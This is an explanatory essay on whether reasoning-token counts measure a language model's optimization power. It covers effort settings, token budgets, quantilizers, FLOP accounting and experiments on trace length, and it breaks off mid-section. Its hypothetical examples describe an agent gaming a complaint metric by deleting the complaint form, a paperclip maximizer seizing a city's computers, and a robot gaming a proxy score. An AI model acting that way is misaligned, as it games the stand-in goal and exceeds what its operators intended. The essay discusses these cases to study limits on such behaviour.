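# Reasoning-token counts as a measure of how much a language model optimizes

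## What thinking tokens are and why anyone would limit them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and writes them one at a time. To produce a token, the software runs the text so far through the model's layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the choice of model determines which weights (the learned numbers inside the model) handle a request and what each token costs. The choice doesn't determine how many tokens the model will write.

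That number began to matter more with reasoning models. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs a step-by-step intermediate trace before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a published recipe. The recipe uses problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code, and gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Although the trace isn't graded, models trained this way still learn to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct themselves.

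Thinking tokens are the tokens of that trace. They come before the visible answer and, in many current models, also between calls to outside tools. A pair of markers shows where the trace begins and ends, so that an interface can hide it. Raschka calls these markers cosmetic. DeepSeek taught R1 to use them with a small extra reward for correct formatting, and a model trained without them would probably reason about as well. The division between thinking and answer is therefore a formatting convention. The model produces both kinds of token with the same kind of forward pass, and a thinking-token count covers only the text that the model happened to write between the markers.

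Most people who watch thinking-token counts do so because tokens cost money and take time. The count could also matter for AI safety, because if it tracked how hard a model searches for ways to reach its goal, limiting tokens would be an easy way to stop the model from searching too hard.

### Budgets, penalties and effort settings

The bluntest control is a token budget, a cap that applies while the model runs. The simplest kind stops all output. OpenAI marks a response that hits the cap as incomplete and warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, so the user pays for reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests starting with room for at least 25,000 tokens. A gentler version ends only the reasoning. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, as Raschka describes it, the client software prompts the model to finish its reasoning trace near a chosen limit. If the closing marker has not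 appeared by then, the software inserts it, and the model writes its answer from an unfinished trace.

A length penalty works earlier, in training. A minimal version of the reward is

R = A − λn

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens and λ is the price of one token. With λ at 0.0001, a correct answer in 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 and the same answer in 6,000 tokens earns 0.4. The 4,000 extra tokens pay for themselves only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. Training on this reward pushes the model to drop tokens that earn less than they cost. The formula is silent on how the model should do that, and on what becomes of the work those tokens carried.

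An effort setting lets the user choose a level such as low or high, and developers often use a length penalty to train models to follow it. When Thinking Machines trained its open-weight model Inkling, it put a requested effort level in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and penalized each token more heavily at low effort. It has not published the exact formula. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for its different modes, each with its own length penalty, and then distilled them into one model. Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples that already have the desired length. NVIDIA started Nemotron's medium-effort mode this way, using traces that an OpenAI model had written at medium effort. OpenAI has not published its own method. Based on the open-weight gpt-oss models, Raschka guesses that choosing a level in GPT-5.6 only changes a line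 in the system message, and that OpenAI used both training methods to make this work.

### What the settings of current models govern

OpenAI's effort parameter has seven possible values, from `none` to `max`, though few models accept them all. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, accepts all seven. The parameter "guides the model on how much to think", and at any given level the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. A separate pro mode makes the model do more work for a single answer at the chosen effort level, and OpenAI bills the tokens from all that work together. Another parameter sets a hard cap on all the tokens the model generates, including hidden formatting tokens. The usage report includes reasoning tokens in the output count. A sample in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older edition of the guide, has 1,186 output tokens,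 of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes a broader setting, which affects every token in the response, including tool calls and visible text. Lower effort brings fewer and terser tool calls. But Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5.2 says that effort "barely changes how long the model's replies are", so the difference on that model must lie mostly in thinking and tool use. The same effort level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal, not a strict budget.

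According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, users of Claude's adaptive thinking can set a hard cap only on thinking and answer tokens combined, not on thinking alone. The cap applies to each request, so it does not limit an agent's total across a loop of tool calls. The usage report counts the raw reasoning tokens, even when the user sees only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. In Anthropic's example, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking tokens.

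For Gemini 4 Argon, Google offers low, medium (the default) and high levels, and says the low level reduces the use of thinking tokens. Gemini 4 Hydrogen also has an extra-high level. The older Gemini 2.5 models instead take a number of thinking tokens, up to 32,768 for 2.5 Pro. Google's *Thinking* calls this budget a soft limit, and the smaller 2.5 models may still output reasoning-style text when it is set to zero.

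For the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, Google reports thinking tokens and answer tokens in separate fields and charges for the sum. OpenAI and Anthropic already include thinking tokens in their output counts, so a comparison of output tokens across the three companies requires adding the thinking count only for Google. A developer's forum post, *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, reports that this count is missing at the low thinking level but present at medium and high.

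### Checking a count from outside

Because the companies hide the raw trace, outsiders usually can't recount the reported total. A dispute from July 2026 illustrates what can go wrong. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ben_B (2026) described asking a GPT-5.6 model for a single chess move. The usage report listed 466,818 output tokens and 21,064 reasoning tokens, although the answer was four characters long and the request was capped at 128,000 tokens. Another user then ran a request that correctly stopped at its cap of 16,384 tokens, but the report listed 273,250 output tokens.

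The posters concluded that the billing software was adding the running total again after every segment of reasoning. Their best evidence was the speed each count implied. All 715 of Ben_B's calls ran at 60 to 92 tokens per second if the reasoning count was right, but the worst of them would have had to sustain about 2,000 per second for nearly four minutes if the output count was right. This evidence comes from one customer's logs and a few replications, and OpenAI's support staff escalated the case but did not confirm the fault in the thread. Still, a run that stops at its cap cannot have produced sixteen times the cap, so an accounting error would have misled anyone who used the output field to study how hard the model worked.

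*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a more systematic check than timing, which is only a rough one. PALACE is a language model of one to three billion parameters that reads a prompt and the final answer and predicts how many hidden tokens the provider's model generated. It was trained on reasoning traces of known length from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, with a reward that shrinks in proportion to the relative error. A router first sorts prompts by subject, because a mathematics problem and a medical question of equal length can take very different amounts of reasoning. The auditor flags the provider's reported count if it differs too much from the prediction.

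Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct when it falls within 33 percent of the true count. In one setting they highlight, PALACE is correct 63.81 percent of the time, while the methods they compare it with stay below 50 percent. That is accurate enough to catch a bill several times too large, but not padding of 10 percent on a single call, though errors may partly cancel over many calls. The method also needs the provider to release genuine sample traces from its own models, so users must still trust the provider.

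### Mild optimization

The safety argument for limits starts from the fact that no one can write down everything they want from a task, so an AI system works towards a stand-in such as a score, a set of tests or a sentence of instructions. For ordinary actions, the stand-in and the intention agree. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open complaints. After a modest search, the agent answers complaints, but if it searches through everything it could do, it will eventually consider deleting the complaint form, which scores better than any amount of honest work. A wider search is therefore more likely to produce a top-scoring option that nobody would have wanted.

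Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for extreme solutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, illustrates it on the explanatory website Arbital with an AI that is told to paint one car pink, does so and stops. A harder optimizer would fill the galaxies with pink cars. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed mild optimization among eight open research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They asked how to build a system that stops once it has achieved its goal reasonably well, rather than spending more resources pursuing the best conceivable score.

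The reason to limit effort, rather than just ask for less, is that a system can put unlimited effort into a modest goal. In one of the 2016 paper's examples, the system has to make just 1,000 paperclips, and it uses every resource it has to become surer that it really made them and that its sensors are working. Accepting any plan above a threshold doesn't help much, since an extreme plan clears the threshold too. Taylor's own proposal from the same period, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions, which limits how far the choice can stray from the ordinary. An agent's optimization power is how much a given search has narrowed the possibilities, which is different from the amount of arithmetic the search took.

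Both texts predate reasoning models by years and do not discuss tokens. The guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommend lower effort for speed and cost, and do not mention mild optimization. The idea that a token limit would make a model optimize mildly is a natural inference from these two separate literatures. OpenAI says the model uses reasoning tokens to consider multiple approaches. Fewer tokens should therefore mean fewer approaches, which makes it less likely that an extreme one is among them.

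The inference is weak even if every token counts as work, because the reasoning trace includes checks as well as search. Anthropic tells users that lower effort means briefer thinking and fewer checks. According to the guidance for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Effort*, the model is more likely to skip a check in long agent prompts at the low level. An agent might delete the complaint form because it thought for too long and this was its twentieth idea, or because it acted on its first idea without checking whether it was allowed. A token limit helps in the first case and hurts in the second, and the token count doesn't distinguish between them.

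### Measurement, cap and training target

How accurate the count must be also depends on what a developer uses it for. The least demanding use is measurement, where the developer lets the model run, logs the count, and checks whether it rises with the amount of work. For this, the count only has to correlate with effort across those runs. It can be noisy, and it can miss some of the work as long as it misses a steady share.

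A token count that accurately measured optimization in past runs may be a poor measure of it once tokens are capped, even if the model hasn't changed. A hard limit on output tokens does restrict those tokens, but it is meant to limit work, and the people who build an agent can get more work by other means if the task rewards it. They can switch to a larger model, or send the problem out several times and keep the best reply. Anthropic's per-request cap already permits a version of this, since a long task can take more requests.

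Training a model to lower its thinking-token count does change the model. A length penalty rewards anything that lowers the count without losing correct answers. The model can do less work, but it can also pack its reasoning into fewer tokens or, if the penalty covers only thinking tokens, move it into the visible answer. In the last two cases, the count falls even though some of the work remains, so using the count as a target makes it a worse measure.

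This last use is hard to avoid in practice. If effort settings come from length penalties, as they do for Inkling and DeepSeek V4 and probably for OpenAI's models, then even a developer who only wants to read the token count is reading it from a model that was trained with a penalty on that count. The companies mostly do not publish how strong the penalty was at each effort level.

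## Optimization in bits and computation in FLOPs

The safety argument for limits is about optimization power, but a token count measures, at best, how much arithmetic a model does. Optimization can be measured in bits and computation in FLOPs, so we can work out where the two diverge.

### Optimization power

The usual measure of optimization power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, ordered by what the system prefers, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering. Optimization power is then

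OP = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

where P is the probability under the baseline. Each extra bit means that the baseline would do this well half as often. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small example: the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 2 bits, because the baseline does at least that well a quarter of the time.

Now suppose an agent has 1,024 possible plans, all equally likely under the baseline. The best plan is worth 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. An agent that scores every plan and keeps the winner gets 10 bits. An agent that knows a formula for the best plan, and computes it in one step, also gets 10 bits. A third agent scores all 1,024 plans, throws the scores away and picks at random. It has done as much work as the agent that kept the winner, and its result is no better than a blind draw. (A blind draw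 averages about 1.4 bits on this measure, not zero, because luck alone reaches the top half on half of all draws. The sensible figure to look at is the excess over that average, and for the third agent the excess is zero.)

So a system's optimization power can be high when it does little work and zero when it does a lot. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post noticed this. One complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Another admitted to having confused power and effort for years. An observer can see power without knowing anything about the search behind it, but effort depends on the particular searcher. Yudkowsky himself uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show that the amount of work depends on whose work is counted. The programmers had to build Deep Blue only once, but the machine had to search afresh in every game. The agent with the formula likewise benefits from work that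 someone did earlier. In a language model, training does much of that earlier work and stores the result in the weights.

### What the baseline and the ranking decide

The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. A working program of 200 characters is worth 1,200 bits if the baseline is random typing on a keyboard with 64 symbols and only this one string works. If the baseline is a language model that writes a working program on half of its attempts, any working program is worth 1 bit. Both figures are correct. The large one is evidence that something intelligent was at work, and the small one shows whether this run did better than the model usually does. The useful baseline for judging a token limit is probably what the same model does with little or no thinking.

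Yudkowsky makes the related point that people give little credit to solutions they find obvious, although a chimpanzee might find the same solutions very hard. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco should take more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley, but the measure gives that answer only if the baseline already accounts for the difference in difficulty. The same commenter imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the world you most want and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press.

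The number of bits depends on how outcomes are ranked. Any string of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if someone wanted exactly that string, so an observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can find optimization anywhere. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from part of the evidence and checking whether they predict the rest. For an AI system, the ranking also determines whose success is measured. For example, an agent might reduce the number of open complaints by deleting the complaint form. To detect this, an observer should rank outcomes by the number of open complaints rather than by what the company wants.

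With a coarse ranking of outcomes, the number of bits may not reflect effort at all. Suppose that, in the paperclip example, the baseline yields the 1,000 paperclips half the time, and the ranking distinguishes only success from failure. Success then counts as 1 bit of optimization, even if the system seizes every computer in the city to double-check the count. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee mild behaviour unless the ranking or the baseline takes into account how the system got there. Rankings also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with numerical utilities, but finds that one natural version fails because adding an imaginary, terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the measured optimization arbitrarily low.

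Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to compare practical methods against. Much of the appeal of token counts is that developers get them in the usage report for every call, whereas they can't look up the probability that an unoptimized process would have found a given plan.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer limits optimization in bits directly. Its designer chooses a baseline distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The system sorts the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws one action at random from what is left. It imitates the baseline when q = 1 and approaches a maximizer over the actions in the baseline as q shrinks towards zero.

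*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a useful property of quantilizers, which is that they never make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. For q = 0.01, the factor is 100, or log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is therefore at most about 6.6 bits.

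A 0.01-quantilizer picks every action from the top 1 percent, so each draw scores at least 6.6 bits of optimization power. The design doesn't cap the score of a single draw, but it limits how often high scores occur. The best one-in-a-million action, which scores about 20 bits, comes up on average at most once in 10,000 draws. The average score is about 6.6 bits above that of a blind draw.

The same factor limits harm. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, reports her result that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm, in expectation, as relying on the baseline. For a 0.01-quantilizer the limit is 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If people delete complaint forms once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, even when deletion gets the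 top score and a maximizer would choose it every time.

A system that accepts any plan above a threshold might build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer will rarely do that if building a maximizer is very unusual under the baseline. A quantilizer making paperclips would be safer for the same reason, because the limit applies to actions, and seizing the city's computers is an unusual action however many paperclips result.

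Quantilization doesn't limit computation. A program can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans from the baseline and picking at random among the best 10, or by drawing 100,000 and picking at random among the best 1,000. The second version uses a hundred times the computation and stays just as close to the baseline. The two would count very differently against a token limit, although they behave almost identically.

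The guarantee is only as good as the baseline, which matters especially if the baseline is a language model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the naive method of sampling a model repeatedly and returning the top output. To get better results, it suggests a prompt that asks for the plan of a good and extremely capable person, which raises the quality of every sample before any selection. The selection step still stays within its factor of the new baseline, but that baseline may already be far from what an ordinary person would do, and the cap doesn't include that distance. Letting the model think for longer before each sample would change the baseline in much the same way.

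Other limits come from the theory. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Long tasks are a problem because the factors multiply. Ten choices at q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the baseline, which is almost no constraint. Carey adds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the stand-in score overestimates how well the system is doing. If the score can underestimate it, either plain imitation or plain optimization has the better guarantee. In Carey's three simulated control tasks, quantilizers beat an agent trained to maximize the stand-in each time, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation in only one task.

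### Computation in FLOPs

Computation is easier to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. When a model processes a token, the hardware multiplies each weight in use by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and those are the active parameters. A good approximation for the whole job is

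C ≈ 2 × N × r × T × k + attention + selection

Here N is the number of active parameters, r is how many times each layer runs per token (1 in an ordinary model), T is the number of tokens that pass through the layers in one sample, and k is the number of samples. Thinking tokens are only part of T, which also includes the visible answer and everything the model reads, including the prompt and tool results. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code and thinks for 1,000 does nearly all of its arithmetic outside the thinking trace.

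The factors that multiply T matter even more. The systems below all show 5,000 thinking tokens for their final answer. The figures are illustrative and leave out the computation for attention, selection and the prompt.

| System | Thinking tokens behind the returned answer | Approximate FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion active parameters, one sample | 5,000 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Same model, with another 5,000 tokens in the visible answer | 5,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
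| Same size, but every layer runs four times per token | 5,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 billion active parameters, one sample | 5,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 billion active parameters, best of 16 samples | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row assumes that the developer looks only at the trace behind the chosen answer. Adding up the thinking tokens from all 16 samples would recover the factor of 16, and a bill that covers every sample already includes this total. The total still wouldn't reflect the model's size or the repeated layers.

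In the attention step, the model compares the current token with earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. In standard attention, each earlier token adds about 4 operations per layer for every number in the model's internal vectors. In a model with 10 billion active parameters, 40 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, attention adds about 16 percent to the 20 billion operations that the weights require by the 5,000th token. By about the 30,000th, attention requires as many operations as the weights, so a token there takes twice as much computation as an early one. More efficient forms of attention reduce this growth, so the figures vary by model.

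Selection is the computation used to choose among samples. A test that runs the candidate program may take almost none. A second model of the same size that reads all 16 answers in full does roughly as much arithmetic as the first model did to write them. The first model's thinking-token count includes none of this computation.

### The case for counting tokens anyway

Researchers who compare models by token count know about most of these objections, and one paper defends the practice. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 2,114 questions from recent Chinese high-school exams and scored both accuracy and efficiency. It measured efficiency in completion tokens, which are all the tokens a model generates in a call, including its thinking. It used this count as a substitute for exam time, in preference to seconds or FLOPs.

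They give three reasons. Each generated token corresponds to exactly one forward pass and one billing unit, which ties the count to computing cost and waiting time. The total includes hidden reasoning, and it also reflects wordiness and reasoning style, which they want to include because users pay for both. Finally, the models' tokenizers are similar enough to make the counts comparable. Token counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9 percent across tokenizers, while the number of tokens the models generated differed by a factor of about five.

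This is a reasonable choice for their purpose, since a student waiting for an answer doesn't care how many weights the model used. But Wang, Yin and colleagues also say that a cap on completion tokens isolates the effect of differing hardware speeds and model sizes, and the formula doesn't support that for size. They tested three Qwen3-VL models, with 8 billion, 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, the largest of which uses only 22 billion per token. At their tightest cap, 3,200 tokens, the weights perform about 5 × 10¹³ operations in the 8-billion model, 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in the 235-billion model and 2 × 10¹⁴ in the 32-billion model. The 32-billion model therefore uses about four times as much computation as the smallest model, and more than the largest, which has seven times as many parameters. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the closed models in the test, because the companies don't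 publish the number of active parameters.

The 9 percent figure shows that a token covers about the same amount of exam text in each model, so differences in how models split words into tokens do not badly distort the counts. It does not measure how much arithmetic goes into each token. Calling a token "one billing unit" has a similar limitation, since the price of the unit varies from model to model.

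The defence does establish that a count is meaningful within one model, where N and r stay fixed and each further token adds a further pass. In the same experiment, as Wang, Yin and colleagues tightened the cap to 3,200 tokens, a tenth of the default length, most models fell to about half of their unrestricted accuracy on a set of long problems. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped earliest and most steeply. Each curve shows how one model's accuracy changes with less computation. The ranking of models at a given cap reflects how few tokens they need to solve the problems, and it would probably look different at a given number of FLOPs.

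Even the tokenizer evidence may not carry over to other text. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, cite work showing that the same content takes different numbers of tokens in different languages, and reasoning models often mix languages in their traces. They call tokens "workload units, not universal compute units". They also note that one response might be shorter than another because of a better tokenizer, a different strategy, an answer given too early, or a run that hit its limit. Only some of these mean that the model needed less work. To separate these causes, they plan to record time, memory and energy alongside tokens in a study of at least 47,520 runs covering English and seven other languages, but they have no results yet.

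### What a stand-in for optimization has to do

A thinking-token count needs three properties to be a useful measure of optimization. It has to rise when optimization rises, at least on average over the runs being judged. It has to be comparable across systems, so that 5,000 tokens from one model indicate roughly as much optimization as 5,000 from another. And it has to keep working after developers have trained models to use fewer thinking tokens.

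We need experiments to tell whether the token count rises with optimization, even within one model. A model does more arithmetic when it generates more tokens, but the agent that scored 1,024 plans and then picked one at random shows that arithmetic can have no effect on the result. Token counts look like a poor way to compare different systems even before any experiment. Systems with equal counts can differ sixteenfold in computation, as in the table, and two models that did equal computation could still achieve very different numbers of bits of optimization if one had learned the formula in training.

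The hardest test of a measure is whether it stays informative when a model is trained on it. One of Carey's tasks shows that a measure can pass the other tests and fail this one. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling, and the stand-in score was how far the robot leaned forward. In about 3,800 human-controlled runs, those with the most lean were also better, and an agent that imitated the top 1 percent by lean did substantially better than one that imitated all the runs. But when Carey trained an agent to maximize lean, it tipped forward and fell over, so lean was useless as a training target even though it was informative about human play. A length penalty makes the token count a training target too, so the count is open to the same failure.

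## How well the count tracks effort within one model

Within one model, a longer trace always means more arithmetic. Experiments can show whether longer traces also correlate with harder problems, better results or a different kind of work.

### Length and difficulty

If the count tracks effort, it should rise when the same model gets harder problems. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested this with 21 kinds of grid-based logic puzzle, using five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. Each entry below therefore averages 105 attempts. Token figures are completion tokens in thousands, and percentages are the share of puzzles solved.

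| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2 (84%) | 10.2 (70%) | 17.3 (58%) | 19.9 (6%) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.3 (70%) | 19.0 (45%) | 23.1 (21%) | 23.6 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 (77%) | 20.6 (53%) | 27.0 (45%) | 36.8 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10.6 (77%) | 29.7 (56%) | 43.8 (41%) | 61.3 (1%) |

Every model wrote more at each harder level, but the increase didn't keep pace with the difficulty. From the third level to the fourth, GPT-5's success rate fell from 58 percent to 6 percent, while its token count rose by 15 percent. Qwen 3's count rose by only 2 percent, so judging by that count alone, the two levels would seem about equally hard. Berdoz and colleagues cite earlier puzzle experiments in which models wrote less as they neared the point of failure, so the count may even fall on the hardest problems.

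At the hardest level, Kimi K2 wrote about 61,000 tokens per puzzle and solved one puzzle in 105. If the ranking of outcomes distinguishes only solved from unsolved, nearly all of that computation achieved zero bits of optimization. Some of the increase in tokens on harder puzzles also comes from longer answers, because completion tokens include the visible answer and harder puzzles often have larger grids to write out.

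Human response times are another measure of difficulty. De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning traces for problems that took people longer. The correlation (r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation) averaged 0.57 within a task and reached 0.97 across seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison on six of the tasks with OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The token count rose with human response time on every task, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91.

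The most detailed evidence comes from their arithmetic problems, which had easier and harder versions, such as sums without and with carrying, or sums of two numbers and of three. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. A model that padded every answer would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

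Question length alone could make token counts correlate with human response times, because people take longer to read long questions and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length in a study of abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some facts, and GPT-OSS-120B's count still rose with human response time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items based on invented words that resemble real ones, found this relation in OpenAI's o4-mini but no general correspondence across reasoning models.

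A model might also write at length because a problem is unfamiliar, whatever its difficulty. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, found the shortest path. Every search step adds an entry to the record, so its length exactly measures how much work the maze takes A*. The trained model writes such a record before it gives a path.

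All the training mazes came from one generator. On new mazes from that generator, the model found a correct path 80 percent of the time, and its traces got longer as the A* records did. On mazes from a quite different generator, this relation disappeared. The easiest problems were grids with no walls, yet the model solved only 5 out of 100, and on some of them it kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, concludes that trace length depends more on whether a problem lies outside the training distribution than on how much computation it needs.

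It isn't clear how far this carries over to reasoning models in everyday use. The maze model learned by imitating traces, without any reward for correct answers. Hu and Wang cite evidence that this difference matters. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for reasoning models but 0.34 for smaller models fine-tuned on their traces. An unfamiliar problem may also be harder for a particular model. But the empty grids show that a very long trace can come from a model that has stopped making progress on an easy problem.

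### Where the extra tokens go

Berdoz and colleagues also looked at what the tokens contain. They took traces in which open-weight models had solved a puzzle called Tents, and used other language models to split each trace into single claims and link each claim to the earlier ones it follows from. They then started one unit of flow at the claims that rest on no others, let it run along the links, and recorded how widely it spread. Their measure of efficiency is

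η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the trace, C is the number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, which is larger when the flow spreads over many claims. A trace that goes straight to the solution scores near 1, and one that wanders scores lower.

Efficiency had almost no relation to token count (r = −0.05, or −0.12 in another comparison in the same paper). Longer traces did contain more checking, as the ratio of verification claims to claims that support the solution rose with token count (r = 0.53). A token count would look much the same whether the extra checks were harmless, as when a model rechecks a puzzle, or dangerous, as when a system that has made its 1,000 paperclips keeps confirming the total.

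This evidence covers only one kind of puzzle. The efficiency score applies only to solved puzzles, so it can't explain the long failures in the table. The extraction is also imperfect. In a manual check of 200 inferred links, 75.5 percent were fully correct.

Some reasoning tokens do no useful work. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, each repeated token takes a full forward pass but explores nothing. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on programming tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. For several pairings of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs hit the limit while the model was still reasoning, and so produced no program. Of all the runs that ended this way, 94 percent had a loop in the trace, defined as a passage repeated at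 least three times over at least 2,000 characters.

Loops are easy to find with a text search, and a developer could screen out this kind of padding and lose hardly any of the long traces that led to an answer. Of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer, 99 percent had no loop.

Subtler padding is harder to remove. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by the probability the model gave it, compared with the average for the same trace. In one trace, the model wrote an early "Wait" with above-average probability and then identified its misreading of the problem. Later uses of "Wait" had probabilities far below the average, and one of them reopened a step that the model had already confirmed, adding about 700 tokens.

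They also sorted responses by their share of above-average tokens. From the lowest quarter to the highest, accuracy rose by 31.4 percent and length fell by 57 percent. Easy problems could explain much of that pattern, since a model is likely to answer them confidently, briefly and correctly.

Zeng and colleagues then trained models to write fewer low-scoring tokens. The average response of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. We can't tell from this result whether the extra tokens had contributed nothing to the original model's answers or whether the retrained model does the same work in denser text.

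### What a longer trace buys

Correlations between length and accuracy are hard to interpret, because hard problems make traces longer and answers less accurate. Twist and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting off each model's reasoning at a set limit, so that the model had to answer. They ran the same tasks with limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000.

For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. On the harder programming problems, four of the seven models generally kept improving at higher limits. On short questions about the inputs and outputs of a given function, the Qwen models gained little after the first few thousand tokens. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning trace. The plateau doesn't prove that late tokens are useless, because a 28,000-token limit has no effect on a trace that ends on its own after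 5,000.

CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 percentage points from a moderate limit, compared with reasoning without one. Much of this gain probably came from giving an answer at all, since the model often ran out of tokens without the limit. Twist and colleagues also picked the best limit for each model after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably gain less. Stating a limit in the prompt worked much less well. When they asked the models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens, the share of traces over that limit fell substantially in only one model, from 36 to 22 percent.

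The accuracy curve is the closest these experiments come to plotting optimization power against tokens. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of problems without reasoning and 65 percent with it, a gain as large as Qwen3-32B's on one of the harder benchmarks. If the model without reasoning is the baseline and the problems are treated as interchangeable, each solution counts as log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits, however many tokens the model used. The average over all attempts rises from 0.53 to 0.86 bits. The whole reasoning trace therefore adds about a third of a bit per attempt, and further tokens add nothing where the curve is flat.

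Too much reasoning may lower accuracy, an effect researchers call overthinking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared R1's shorter and longer attempts at the same competition problems. On several of them, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. Differences in difficulty can't explain the fall, because the problem is the same each time. But an early mistake may also have made some attempts longer. On multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve, whatever the length of the trace.

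Commercial models show diminishing returns too. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on graduate-level science questions raised reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7 to 85.5 percent, and that higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that on tasks with very long inputs, reasoning models often did worse than their base models, partly because they used up their budget without making much progress.

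### What the effort setting changes

A higher effort level might make a model work differently as well as longer. Hu and Wang tested one version of this idea by running both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on all six tasks and checking whether the correlation between token counts and human response times changed. The correlation should rise with effort if more effort made the model follow the structure of a problem more closely, and peak at medium if too much effort led to overthinking.

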